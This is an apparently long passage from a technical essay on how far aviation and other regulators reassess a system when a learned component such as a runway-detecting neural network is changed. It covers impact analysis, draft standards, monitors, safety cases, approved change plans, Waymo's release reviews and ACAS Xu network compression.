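| A novel method of building a component | No | The change does not rise to the level of the whole aircraft |

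The landing aid's maker could find support here for either answer. Pilots still fly the approach, so the aid is not an automatic landing system, and the last row suggests that novelty alone does not make a component significant. On the other hand, the original approval probably assumed that a failed position source would raise a flag, and a network that returns four runway corners for a photograph of open sea violates that assumption.

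The FAA classifies a change as "significant" or "not significant" to decide which edition of its rules applies, not to measure danger. It might well call the camera "not significant" and add special conditions, which are requirements it writes for novel features that its standards don't cover. A learned component could therefore be among the riskiest parts of an aircraft without counting as a significant change.

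Until 2012, the rule required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied, which literally meant the entire aircraft. Nobody did this in practice, so the FAA reworded the rule to cover only the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) records an objection from Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, which feared that applicants would now assess each change within its own component and overlook the combined effect on the aircraft.

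The FAA replied that it had narrowed only what the applicant must demonstrate. It would still judge whether a change was significant by considering the whole aircraft and earlier changes. It gave the example of a new fitting on a passenger seat. The fitting affects the seat's structure, so the applicant must address the structural rules for emergency landings, but can leave out the rule that covers the seat fabric. Whether engineers can treat a neural network this way depends on how well they can trace its effects.

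### Tracing the effects

Engineers call this tracing change impact analysis. It covers the requirements, parts and earlier test results that a change affects, and the hardest step is deciding where the effects end. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which the FAA set up partly because of a law that followed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, has proposed a method that sorts every part and function of the aircraft into four categories. The FAA can reject the proposal, but the method is the most explicit version of this approach, and it works for the landing aid.

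| Category | Meaning | In the landing aid's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Directly affected | Engineers changed it on purpose | The camera, the network, the position calculation and the computer's new input |
| 2. Indirectly affected | Nobody altered it, but it now works under different conditions | The computer's method of blending positions, and the display, which may have to show a correction that jumps |
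| 3. Undetermined | Nobody yet knows whether its conditions changed | The radio receiver, if the camera's cable runs beside its wiring |
| 4. Unaffected | Its conditions are the same | The aircraft's landing gear |

Parts in categories 1 and 2 need a new demonstration that they comply with the rules, while parts in category 4 keep their old one. No part may stay in category 3, so the applicant must either show that the part's conditions haven't changed or count it as affected. For the receiver, an engineer could switch on the camera and measure whether it causes interference in the receiver. If nobody takes the measurement, or it is inconclusive, the receiver moves to category 2.

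The maker can use old data in the new demonstration, including the display's original tests if they happened to include jumping corrections. The display would still count as affected, because its conditions have changed and somebody has to explain why the old tests cover the new conditions. This approach is close to a sensible whole-system reassessment. It differs only in category 4, where the maker explains once why the part is unaffected and does not reopen its records.

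The committee's main example is an aircraft with a new wing. The wing changes the loads on the fuselage where the two join, but an engineer doesn't know in advance how far along the fuselage the change extends. The engineer can find out by taking strain gauge readings further and further from the joint until they match those from the old aircraft.

That method works because the difference in load eventually disappears with distance, but an error in position doesn't fade in the same way. If the detector places the runway 50 metres too far left, the data bus carries that position unchanged, and the full error can reach the display and affect how the pilot steers. Engineers therefore can't use a gauge to find where a learned component's influence ends, and have to trace how other parts use its output.

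The committee's method allows for this by having the applicant widen the affected area, after the first sorting, to fit rules that concern the whole aircraft. If an applicant replaces a cockpit display, a physical analysis might cover only the unit, its bracket and its wiring. But the system safety rule also covers what happens if the display misleads the crew, so the affected area grows to include every system that contributes to that failure. It also includes older equipment in the same physical zone, which heat or vibration might damage. Upgrading the flight deck instruments still doesn't require reassessing the safety of the landing gear, because the gear plays no part in those failures.

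An earlier version of the proposal let applicants consider cost while they drew the boundary. A working group of international regulators objected, and the committee agreed to separate the two steps. An applicant must now work out everything the change affects before asking for an exception where compliance would be impractical. This is a strength because it stops a maker from calling a part unaffected just because testing it would be expensive.

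If the maker traces effects honestly, there is little disagreement about the landing aid itself. The detector, computer and display are all affected, and the sensor can be excluded only after a check for interference. But the aircraft's engines, wings and landing gear stay out of the analysis, so the amount of work this approach saves depends largely on the size of the system receiving the component.

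The analysis also depends on knowing the host system. A company working under a supplemental type certificate may not have the original maker's design data. It can see that the flight computer accepts a position, but it may not know what the computer's designers assumed about errors in that position. It can therefore complete all four categories in good faith and still miss the most important entry.

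### A boundary around the learned component

Impact analysis shows which parts of the host need new evidence, but not how to produce evidence about the network. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, have been writing a joint standard for that purpose since 2019, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft.

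The central idea is a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. In the landing aid, the constituent would include the network and the software that crops and scales each image. The geometric calculation that turns runway corners into a position could stay outside, as ordinary software. A constituent can contain several software and hardware items or form part of one item.

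Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how work passes into this unit and out again. For the landing aid, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. System engineers work out how the aid's functions could fail and how bad each failure would be. This gives the design assurance level.
2. They give the constituent its requirements, such as the accuracy of the corners and the approaches on which it must work.
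3. The machine learning team turns these into requirements for the data and the model. It collects images and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
4. The team trains the network, then checks the datasets, the image processing and the trained network against the requirements.
5. Software and hardware engineers build the network into flight equipment under the standards they already use, including DO-178C for software.
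6. Engineers check that the network performs in the aircraft's equipment as it did when the team trained it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they can't do this on individual items and have to wait until they have integrated the network.
7. The aid then goes through ordinary system verification.

Work passes from ordinary development to the machine-learning process at step 2 and returns at steps 5 to 7. The committee says the draft "does not disturb" the existing system-level standards and only fills the gap that machine learning creates. The landing aid's maker would therefore add a process for the network and keep the familiar one for everything else.

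The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and the model must not keep learning in service. It also stops at level C, so engineers can't use it if step 1 gives a higher level, as it probably would for the landing aid. These limits reduce the harm an undiscovered weakness could do, but they mean the standard doesn't yet show whether a bounded assessment would be enough for a dangerous function.

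Another weakness is that the committee treats supporting hardware outside the boundary, including sensors, as ordinary hardware that fails at random. That doesn't cover replacing a camera with one that has a different lens, so the boundary works only if the requirements in step 2 specify which lens the network expects. The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee has given to separate groups, so the pilots' response to a jumping correction needs its own assessment.

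SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. They missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans separate reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside the operating domain, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This seems right for a retrained network, because a maker can follow the same careful process twice and get two networks that fail on different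 runways.

A Collins Aerospace project shows how the narrow approach works when little is at stake. Collins, where Cofer works, replaced a demanding calculation that recommends a cruising altitude with a compact neural network. The crew can ignore the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on a way to show compliance within the existing rules. The FAA didn't treat the network's small part in a larger system as a reason to relax its demands. The case is encouraging, but a poor altitude recommendation mostly wastes fuel, so the project is weak evidence about a component that guides an aircraft towards the ground.

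### European rules

EASA's position resembles the draft standard's. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none at levels A or B. If a maker changes the computer that runs the model or the environment in which developers built it, the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically, and an impact analysis must show which assurance objectives need to be reassessed.

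In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

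EASA followed this on 3 June 2026 with a third issue of its concept paper, which serves as guidance until the formal rules are finished. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Comments closed on 12 August. Both documents are proposals, so a maker can't yet rely on either as a settled rule.

In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. Testing only the machine learning constituent can't answer either question. EASA's proportionality principle limits how much evidence a low-risk system needs, not where that evidence comes from.

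The EU's Machinery Regulation, number 2023/1230, is due to apply from January 2027 and lists kinds of machinery that need assessment by an independent body. One entry covers machinery with embedded systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The independent assessment applies "in respect only of those systems", so the rest of the machine doesn't need it, at least where there is no other reason for outside assessment.

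A factory robot might stop when a camera network detects a person nearby. The independent body examines the learned safety system, but this entry gives it no mandate to examine the rest of the robot. The manufacturer remains responsible for assessing the risks of the complete machine. The network might reliably detect people two metres away while the robot's arm needs two and a half metres to stop. The arm could then hit someone even though the detector and the brakes both meet their specifications. The regulation's limits on who checks what are not evidence that the danger stays inside the learned part.

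The wording is also a better fit for a system that keeps learning than for one whose weights stay fixed after training. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a fixed network needs no independent assessment under this entry.

### Contracts between modules

All of these rules assume that engineers can put a boundary around the learned component and keep it there. One way to do this is with a modular safety case. Engineers divide the argument that a system is safe into modules, usually one for each major part. In each module, they record what the part guarantees and what it needs from other parts, and they use contracts to match one part's guarantees to another's needs.

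The detector's module might guarantee ten positions a second, a typical error of no more than 10 metres within the operating domain, and a warning when the aircraft leaves that domain. The flight computer's module would show that the aid gives safe guidance if the detector meets those guarantees. After retraining the network, the maker tests whether the new version still meets them. If it does, nobody needs to reassess the computer's module, and the maker avoids another full review.

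This works only if the contract includes everything that matters to the other side. Suppose the computer averages 25 successive positions to smooth out errors. If each error is independent of the others, averaging *n* positions with a typical error of σ reduces the error to σ/√*n*, so 10 metres becomes 2. But a network that mistakes a strip of fresh tar for the runway's edge will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is:

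σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 7.2 metres, and with a correlation of 1 it is still off by 10. The detector meets its requirement for each position and the computer averages correctly, but the guidance is several times less accurate than the safety case claims because no clause covers repeated errors.

An engineer who thinks of this can add the clause. It is harder to know when the list is complete, because a contract doesn't show what its writers forgot. Some connections don't appear on a software diagram. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee mentions electromagnetic interference between cables, shared data buses that give an attacker a route to other equipment, and new alerts that overload the crew in an emergency. Experience with earlier aircraft helps engineers remember these, but they have much less experience with the ways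 a neural network's errors can cluster.

### Monitors and safety nets

The other technical basis for limiting the reassessment is a runtime monitor, a simple, fully assured part that checks the learned component and takes over when that component crosses a limit. In the landing aid, the monitor might compare the camera's position with the radio receiver's. If the two differed by more than 30 metres, the monitor would disconnect the camera and the computer would return to its old inputs. The maker then needs less confidence in the network, because the safety argument rests mainly on the monitor and the equipment behind it.

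A monitor has to act early enough to help:

time to notice + time to switch + time to recover < time until harm

An aircraft could be 2,000 metres from the runway, approaching at 70 metres a second, with guidance that follows the camera. If the camera's sideways error grows from zero by one metre a second, the aircraft will be 29 metres off the centreline when it reaches the runway about 29 seconds later. That is beyond the edge of a runway 45 metres wide, but the monitor, working as specified, won't have reacted because the difference is still below 30 metres.

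A limit of 10 metres would trip after 10 seconds and leave nearly 19 seconds to recover. But if the camera and the receiver sometimes differ by 12 metres on good approaches, the tighter limit will disconnect a working camera. Crews who see this often may stop trusting the aid or look for a way to switch the monitor off.

The monitor also needs something reliable to compare the camera with. Good radio and satellite signals provide that on some approaches, but the camera is most useful when those signals are missing. Without them, the monitor can still reject impossible outputs, such as a runway that moves 200 metres between frames, but it can't easily reject a position that is plausible and wrong. Regulators haven't settled how much credit a maker gets for a monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors among the emerging methods that might become an accepted way to show compliance.

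A safety net avoids the timing problem by finding the errors before flight. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center apply one to simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The full system looks up its advice in a table that needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory in raw form, while current avionics have hundreds of megabytes. A neural network can store most of this advice in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

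The researchers ran the network on every entry in the simplified tables and compared its answers with the tables' advice. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the data. They stored the correct advice for every mismatch in a small second table, which overrides the network for those inputs, so the combined system gave the right answer for every entry. It was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

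This guarantee is much stronger than a monitor's, but it covers only the points in the table, and a real encounter can fall between them. An earlier safety net verified whole regions between points, though only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The newer method also guarantees only that the network agrees with the table, so the network will repeat any bad advice the table contains.

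The landing aid can't have a safety net of this kind, because no table lists the correct runway position for every possible image. If one existed, the maker would have little need for a network. The technique suits learned components that compress known answers, as in collision avoidance or perhaps the Collins altitude adviser.

### How much retraining is too much

Even with a sound boundary, the maker needs to know when a retrained network has changed enough to reopen the rest of the case. For aircraft weight, the FAA uses a threshold of 10%. That is a round number, but an engineer can calculate what a 10% change does to the structure because weight has a known relationship to load. A threshold for a neural network needs a similar connection to harm, which the obvious measures don't provide.

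The share of weights that changed doesn't measure how much the network's behavior changed, since retraining can alter every weight and leave the outputs nearly the same. Average accuracy is a better measure, but it can hide a dangerous shift. Suppose both versions of a network are tested on 1,000 approaches, 20 at each of 50 airports. The old version fails on 10, and the new one fails on 8, all at the same airport. The overall failure rate drops from 1% to 0.8%, so the update would count as an improvement under a threshold based on the average, even though the new version fails on 40% of approaches at that airport.

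The maker could instead set limits for each airport and type of weather, based on the error that the flight computer can tolerate. That would justify the thresholds, but it needs many more test approaches and still depends on someone choosing the right categories. For the baseline, the maker can borrow from the FAA's treatment of weight. The maker should compare each new network with the last fully assessed version, not the one it replaces. Otherwise, if each update may add one metre to the typical error, ten updates can add ten metres without any of them crossing the limit.

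## The case for a maintained safety case instead of a level

Whether engineers reassess the whole landing aid or only the parts a change affects, their judgement applies to one version and is out of date after the next retraining. Supporters of the third view conclude that the maker should maintain a safety case instead of trying to preserve a rating, and should correct the argument and its evidence whenever something they depend on changes.

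A maintained safety case is appealing partly because learned components can change quickly. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in military equipment, in which armed forces buy hardware over decades but the AI models it carries may need updates within days or hours. A landing aid doesn't need hourly updates, but retraining its network every three months would produce 80 versions over a 20-year service life, and a readiness level assessed at the start would describe only the first.

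A level also omits the reasons for it. An engineer who finds "TRL 6" in a file five years later can't tell from the number whether the rating depended on a particular lens. If the file contains an argument that mentions the lens, the engineer can check whether the aircraft still has that lens.

Evidence can become outdated even when nobody has modified the aircraft. If an airport resurfaces a runway with darker asphalt, the network's tests on the old surface become less relevant. Change impact analysis wouldn't catch this, because it begins when someone proposes a change to the product.

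### A small safety case for the landing aid

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. An argument explains why the evidence, such as a test result or a proof, supports the claim. The argument usually holds only under certain assumptions.

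Suppose the maker claims that version 12 of the network won't lead the aircraft dangerously far from the centreline on good-weather approaches to 50 listed airports. The aid's runtime monitor disconnects the camera if the camera and the radio receiver disagree by more than 10 metres. The maker argues that the network is rarely wrong, that the monitor catches its errors, and that the crew can then recover.

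| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption | Change that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network rarely misplaces the runway by more than 10 metres | 3,000 test approaches without such an error | The camera has the same lens as in the tests | A maintenance engineer fits a different lens |
| The tests resemble approaches in service | Records of the airports, light and weather in the tests | The runways still look the same | An airport resurfaces its runway |
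| The monitor disconnects the camera after a larger error | Bench tests with false positions | The radio receiver has a good signal | An airport switches off its radio beams for repairs |
| The crew regains the centreline after a disconnection | Simulator sessions with 20 crews | Crews are used to disconnections | A better network disconnects so rarely that crews get out of practice |

Two of these changes happen at an airport, and the maker may never hear of them unless someone is assigned to check for them. In the last row, an improvement to the network weakens the evidence about the crew. Engineers who retested only the network would see better results and have no reason to look at the simulator sessions.

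The evidence in the first row also applies only to version 12. If a network fails on a fraction *p* of approaches, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 approaches without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Version 13 starts with no approaches of its own, and 300 without a failure would support a limit of only 1 in 100. If the maker can justify counting version 12's approaches as well, the limit becomes 1 in 1,100. The maker's judgement about how similar the two versions are therefore affects this limit more than the new flights.

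### Updating the evidence after a change

The basic tool is a record of what each test covered. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots that revise their own training, recommends recording which checks engineers ran against which component versions, with a rule that marks the dependent checks as stale when a version changes. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes labelling every piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed.

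When version 13 replaces version 12, the 3,000 test approaches become stale. The monitor's bench tests remain valid because they depend on the monitor's software and the radio receiver, and neither has changed. The simulator sessions remain valid only if version 13 disconnects about as often as version 12 did.

Engineers can automate some of this sorting. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that uses a model of the system to mark each element of a safety case for reuse, rechecking or revision. It also covers a method that relies on people to rule out false alarms. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers decide whether each element that needs work calls for a new proof, a new simulation or a manual review, and set priorities by cost and importance to safety.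 Software can rerun the inexpensive checks so that people can examine the claims where a mistake would do most harm.

The amount of retesting depends on the kind of change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, suggests that minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check whether something that used to work has stopped working. A change to the robot's body, its authority to act, the hazards it meets or its core behaviour may require evaluating the whole system again. By that rule, correcting a label in the detector's log files needs a targeted test, but letting the flight computer follow the camera alone when the radio signal fails needs a new system evaluation, because it gives the network new authority.

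Retraining is hard to classify this way. Engineers can't base the amount of testing on whether the network's core behaviour has changed, because they don't know that until they test it. A sensible maker would decide which results would trigger the full evaluation, then begin with targeted tests.

Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The maker shows that it followed its change procedure, that monitored indicators stayed within limits set in advance, and that someone approved the revised case. It also shows that any decline in the new version's safety test results is not statistically significant.

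If retraining has made the network worse, a maker that tests less is more likely to meet that statistical condition. Suppose the network's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. In 200 test approaches with each version, the maker would expect about two failures from the old network and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need roughly 2,300 approaches with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. A better condition, which Lee and colleagues require in another of their patterns, is for the maker to show that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. A small test then counts against the maker, because it can't rule out a large decline.

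All of these methods miss dependencies that nobody wrote down. If the record doesn't link the simulator sessions to the rate of disconnections, the sessions will still look valid after version 13 arrives. The connections between parts need version numbers for the same reason. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that interface specifications should change along with the model, its training data and its operating domain. Srivastava's expiry dates offer some protection because someone eventually has to look at every item. But Srivastava has tried the method only on an invented example, an AI agent that handles refunds, and states that its new elements have no empirical validation yet.

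### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Even with a current safety case, the maker needs to know when a regulator must review the system again. The maker and regulator can agree in advance on which changes the maker can make without another review.

The EU's AI Act uses a "substantial modification" test to decide when a changed system needs a new assessment. The test applies to high-risk systems, whose intended purpose means they could affect safety or people's rights. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a change triggers a new assessment if the original one did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that expects to retrain its model can therefore describe the retraining in the first assessment and avoid a new one each time.

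The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley, drawing on descriptions from 2021, say that the manufacturer specifies which changes it expects to make to the model, then sets out a protocol for making them while keeping the device safe and effective. Monitoring in real use accompanies the plan.

The landing aid's maker could write a similar plan, even though the aid isn't a medical device. Suppose the plan allows retraining on new good-weather images from the same camera and adding airports with the same runway markings. The protocol requires 100 test approaches at each new airport and sets a maximum failure rate for every airport.

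| Proposed change | Inside the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more images of runways still wet after rain | Yes | The plan allows new good-weather images from the same camera |
| Adding an airport with the same markings | Yes, after 100 test approaches | The plan allows it and specifies the test |
| Releasing a retrained network that fails too often at one airport | No | The plan allows retraining, but this network failed the protocol |
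| Fitting a different lens | No | All the evidence comes from the original camera |
| Using the aid at night | No | Night approaches are outside the operating domain |
| Following the camera without a radio signal | No | The monitor would have nothing to compare the camera with |

Under such a plan, the regulator approves a method for producing networks without seeing each network, so the approval depends heavily on the protocol. If the maximum failure rate is too high, the regulator has approved a series of bad networks in advance. The plan also covers only changes that its writers thought of.

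A change can satisfy these rules and still surprise users. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", in which a user can't understand why the same input now gives a different output. People who work with a system learn how it behaves, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Pilots might know, for example, that the landing aid tends to place one runway slightly too far left, and allow for it. If retraining removes the error, the same allowance takes them off the centreline. Ferrario and Hatherley want makers to tell users only about changes that cross a set threshold, because announcing every change would overload them. The landing aid's safety case therefore has to cover what crews know about the current version.

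### How Waymo approves a software release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the basic rule that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses to decide whether a new release is ready. Waymo sets performance criteria before it launches a new software version or widens the operating domain, and it delays the launch or expansion if a review finds that the cars aren't ready.

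*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how each review applies twelve criteria to one configuration of software, hardware and vehicle for one planned deployment.

| Criterion | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the safety requirements that follow |
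| Cybersecurity | Engineers have assessed and dealt with serious vulnerabilities |
| Verification and validation | Requirements pass their tests, or someone has assessed the risk of those that don't |
| Collision avoidance | The car does well enough against a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive driver, when other road users create a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crash rates, by severity, compare acceptably with those of human drivers |
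| Impeded progress | The car rarely stops improperly, gets stranded or delays traffic |
| Rules of the road | The car meets targets for obeying traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | The car behaves acceptably close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Tests cover the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers have judged each bug by its worst plausible result and resolved it |
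| Risk management | Staff resolve any risk above "very low" within a set time |
| Field safety | Staff monitor cars in service and can suspend some or all of them |

Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes performance targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and makes the final decision after it. The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can limit the total mileage, divide that mileage between cities, exclude a difficult condition such as dense fog, or introduce the software to a few cars at a time.

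None of the twelve criteria formally takes priority, and the reviewers combine them by judgement. Favarò and colleagues say that no method yet exists for combining such different risks into a single number. They also say that a single event has blocked an entire deployment, so a good overall assessment does not guarantee approval.

Waymo writes new reports for each release but doesn't collect all the data again. It combines tests of the new configuration with driving data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". The landing aid's maker likewise has to judge whether version 12's approaches are still relevant. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data give different degrees of confidence. When Waymo changes the sensors or the model of car, it may add further reviews.

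Waymo's safety case mostly justifies its review process. It covers why the twelve criteria and the methods behind them are reasonable, and whether staff apply them properly. This argument stays fairly stable, and each release supplies new evidence for it. That makes frequent updates practical, but the approach depends on releases that pass the review being safe enough.

Recent events on California's freeways help test that. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Several cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars controlling traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective actions, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The department said cars kept entering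 construction zones despite the corrections.

Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That figure covers all of its driving, and construction closures are probably too small a part of it to affect the average much. If the corrected software went through the usual review, the reviewers either missed the remaining weakness or accepted it. Any process will sometimes approve a release that fails, so this doesn't make the process bad, but it is a reason to doubt that a well-organised, up-to-date case will catch even a weakness the company already knows about.

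### Persuasion, selected evidence and the need for a gate

Critics of safety cases can point out that the maker usually writes the argument and wants it to succeed. Some common forms of argument make it easy to reach the desired conclusion. Lee and colleagues catalogue one in which the maker argues that its system follows a certain safety framework, and that any system following the framework is acceptably safe. The second premise assumes most of what the maker needs to prove. Waymo also relies on a premise of this kind, but supports it with an argument for each criterion.

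A safety case can also look rigorous and contain a mistake. Lee and colleagues give an example in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. They claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In 200 synthetic cases, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues set a 5% limit on the difference between the old and new processes, but they compare that limit with 2.8%, the new process's own rate of inconsistency. The actual difference is 0.2 percentage points in the AI's favour, so the conclusion still holds. However, a five-point limit would also have allowed inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%, which hardly fits a claim that the new process is "at least as" reliable. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that either of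 them is right.

The usual reply is to separate the people who write the case from those whose work it defends. At Waymo, a team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, and the owners of the methods check that the team has described them correctly. Another reviewer then looks for bias. This probably helps, but these reviewers all work inside the company.

Outside reviewers can do more if the safety case gives them something definite to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of an AI company's safety case, says that a case must define the system it covers, including its tools and surroundings. It should also list the events that require reassessment and the conditions under which the case no longer holds. A maker that has written these down will find it harder to explain away a later failure.

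Selected evidence is a particular problem with retraining, because a maker can easily train many networks and submit the one that tests best. Suppose it trains ten, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 approaches. Each network has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so if the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. The maker could then present that network's 300 clean approaches as evidence of a failure rate below 1%, even though its true rate is 1%, like that of the other nine.

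The maker can avoid this by testing the chosen network again on fresh approaches and recording the results for all ten. Setting the pass mark before testing also helps, and Waymo and Srivastava both recommend it. Srivastava adds that the record should show how independent the evidence is, and that nobody should treat an unresolved question as a sign of safety. These rules limit what the maker can do with its results, but it can still choose easy approaches to test on unless an outsider chooses some of them.

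Buyers and programme managers object on more practical grounds. Someone responsible for forty components can't read forty safety cases before each meeting, but can quickly compare a number from 1 to 9 with a requirement. Supporters of safety cases can answer that the manager can be given a yes or no while the engineers keep the reasons. Even a long safety case may lead to a short decision, such as approval of version 13 for 50 airports in good weather until the end of June.

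A level could summarise the safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six, from T0 to T5, and ties each to a particular system, task, environment and body of evidence. A robot's level can't be higher than its weakest safety-critical area allows, and the top level requires a process for checking whether old evidence still justifies what the robot may do. The scale is meant for analysis, not certification. Unlike a TRL on its own, a T-level would no longer hold once its supporting evidence lapsed.

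A maintained safety case works less well for comparing suppliers. Waymo (2025) says that companies developing automated vehicles have no consensus on how to build a case for deployment. Favarò and colleagues leave numerical targets out of their criteria because industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Two makers could therefore present complete, honest cases with very different limits, and a buyer would struggle to tell which product was safer.

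A manager may also have to choose between two cameras years before either is part of a landing aid. There is no finished system for a safety case to describe yet, but the manager can still use TRLs to distinguish a camera that has flown on a test aircraft from one that has only worked in a laboratory.

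## Does a component's test record predict how the system behaves?

Limited reassessment works only if component tests reliably predict how the whole system behaves. If a retrained network meets its guarantees but makes the landing aid worse, a maker that tests only the network won't detect the problem.

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which is about systems that combine several AI models, puts the optimistic assumption into an equation:

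performance of the whole = h(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

Each p is the performance of one of the L parts, and h rises whenever any p rises. The paper also assumes that improving one part doesn't hurt the others. It makes these assumptions to simplify the analysis, by analogy with computers, where a better processor or more memory often helps. The SRL has a similar assumption built in, since raising a component's TRL can never lower the index.

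Most component tests are open-loop, which means engineers feed the component recorded inputs and score its outputs. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs affect its later inputs. If the landing aid steers the aircraft slightly left, the next image shows the runway from further left, and the recordings may not include that view.

### A collision-avoidance prototype

Researchers have tested one learned component both on its own and as part of a system. The component comes from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system takes in seven numbers, including the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds and its own previous instruction. It then selects one of five instructions: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees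 a second), or "clear of conflict" (no turn).

The prototype looked up scores for these instructions in a table covering 120 million situations. Even after engineers reduced it, the table took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space.

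The network chose a different instruction from the table in 2% of situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues think this is because the network's output varies smoothly between the table's points. An engineer who knew only about the 2% disagreement would have expected the system to get slightly worse.

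That network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones. Each handles one combination of the previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. In 10 million new simulations, the small networks reversed the direction of a turn in 4.8% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for an updated table. They also had more near-collisions, at 1.85 per 10,000 compared with the table's 1.47.

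Much of the trouble came from software that was already in the system. This software adjusts the scores before the system picks an instruction, for example to make the system less likely to end a strong turn too early. Julian and colleagues had trained the networks to exaggerate the gap between the best instruction's score and the rest. This helped the networks' advice match the table's well before the adjustments, but it also made the gap too wide for the adjustments to change the choice.

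After Julian and colleagues corrected this and another training problem, reversals fell to 3.1% and near-collisions to 1.45 per 10,000, slightly below the table's rate. Simulating the whole system had revealed the fault, which had not shown up when the networks were compared with the table.

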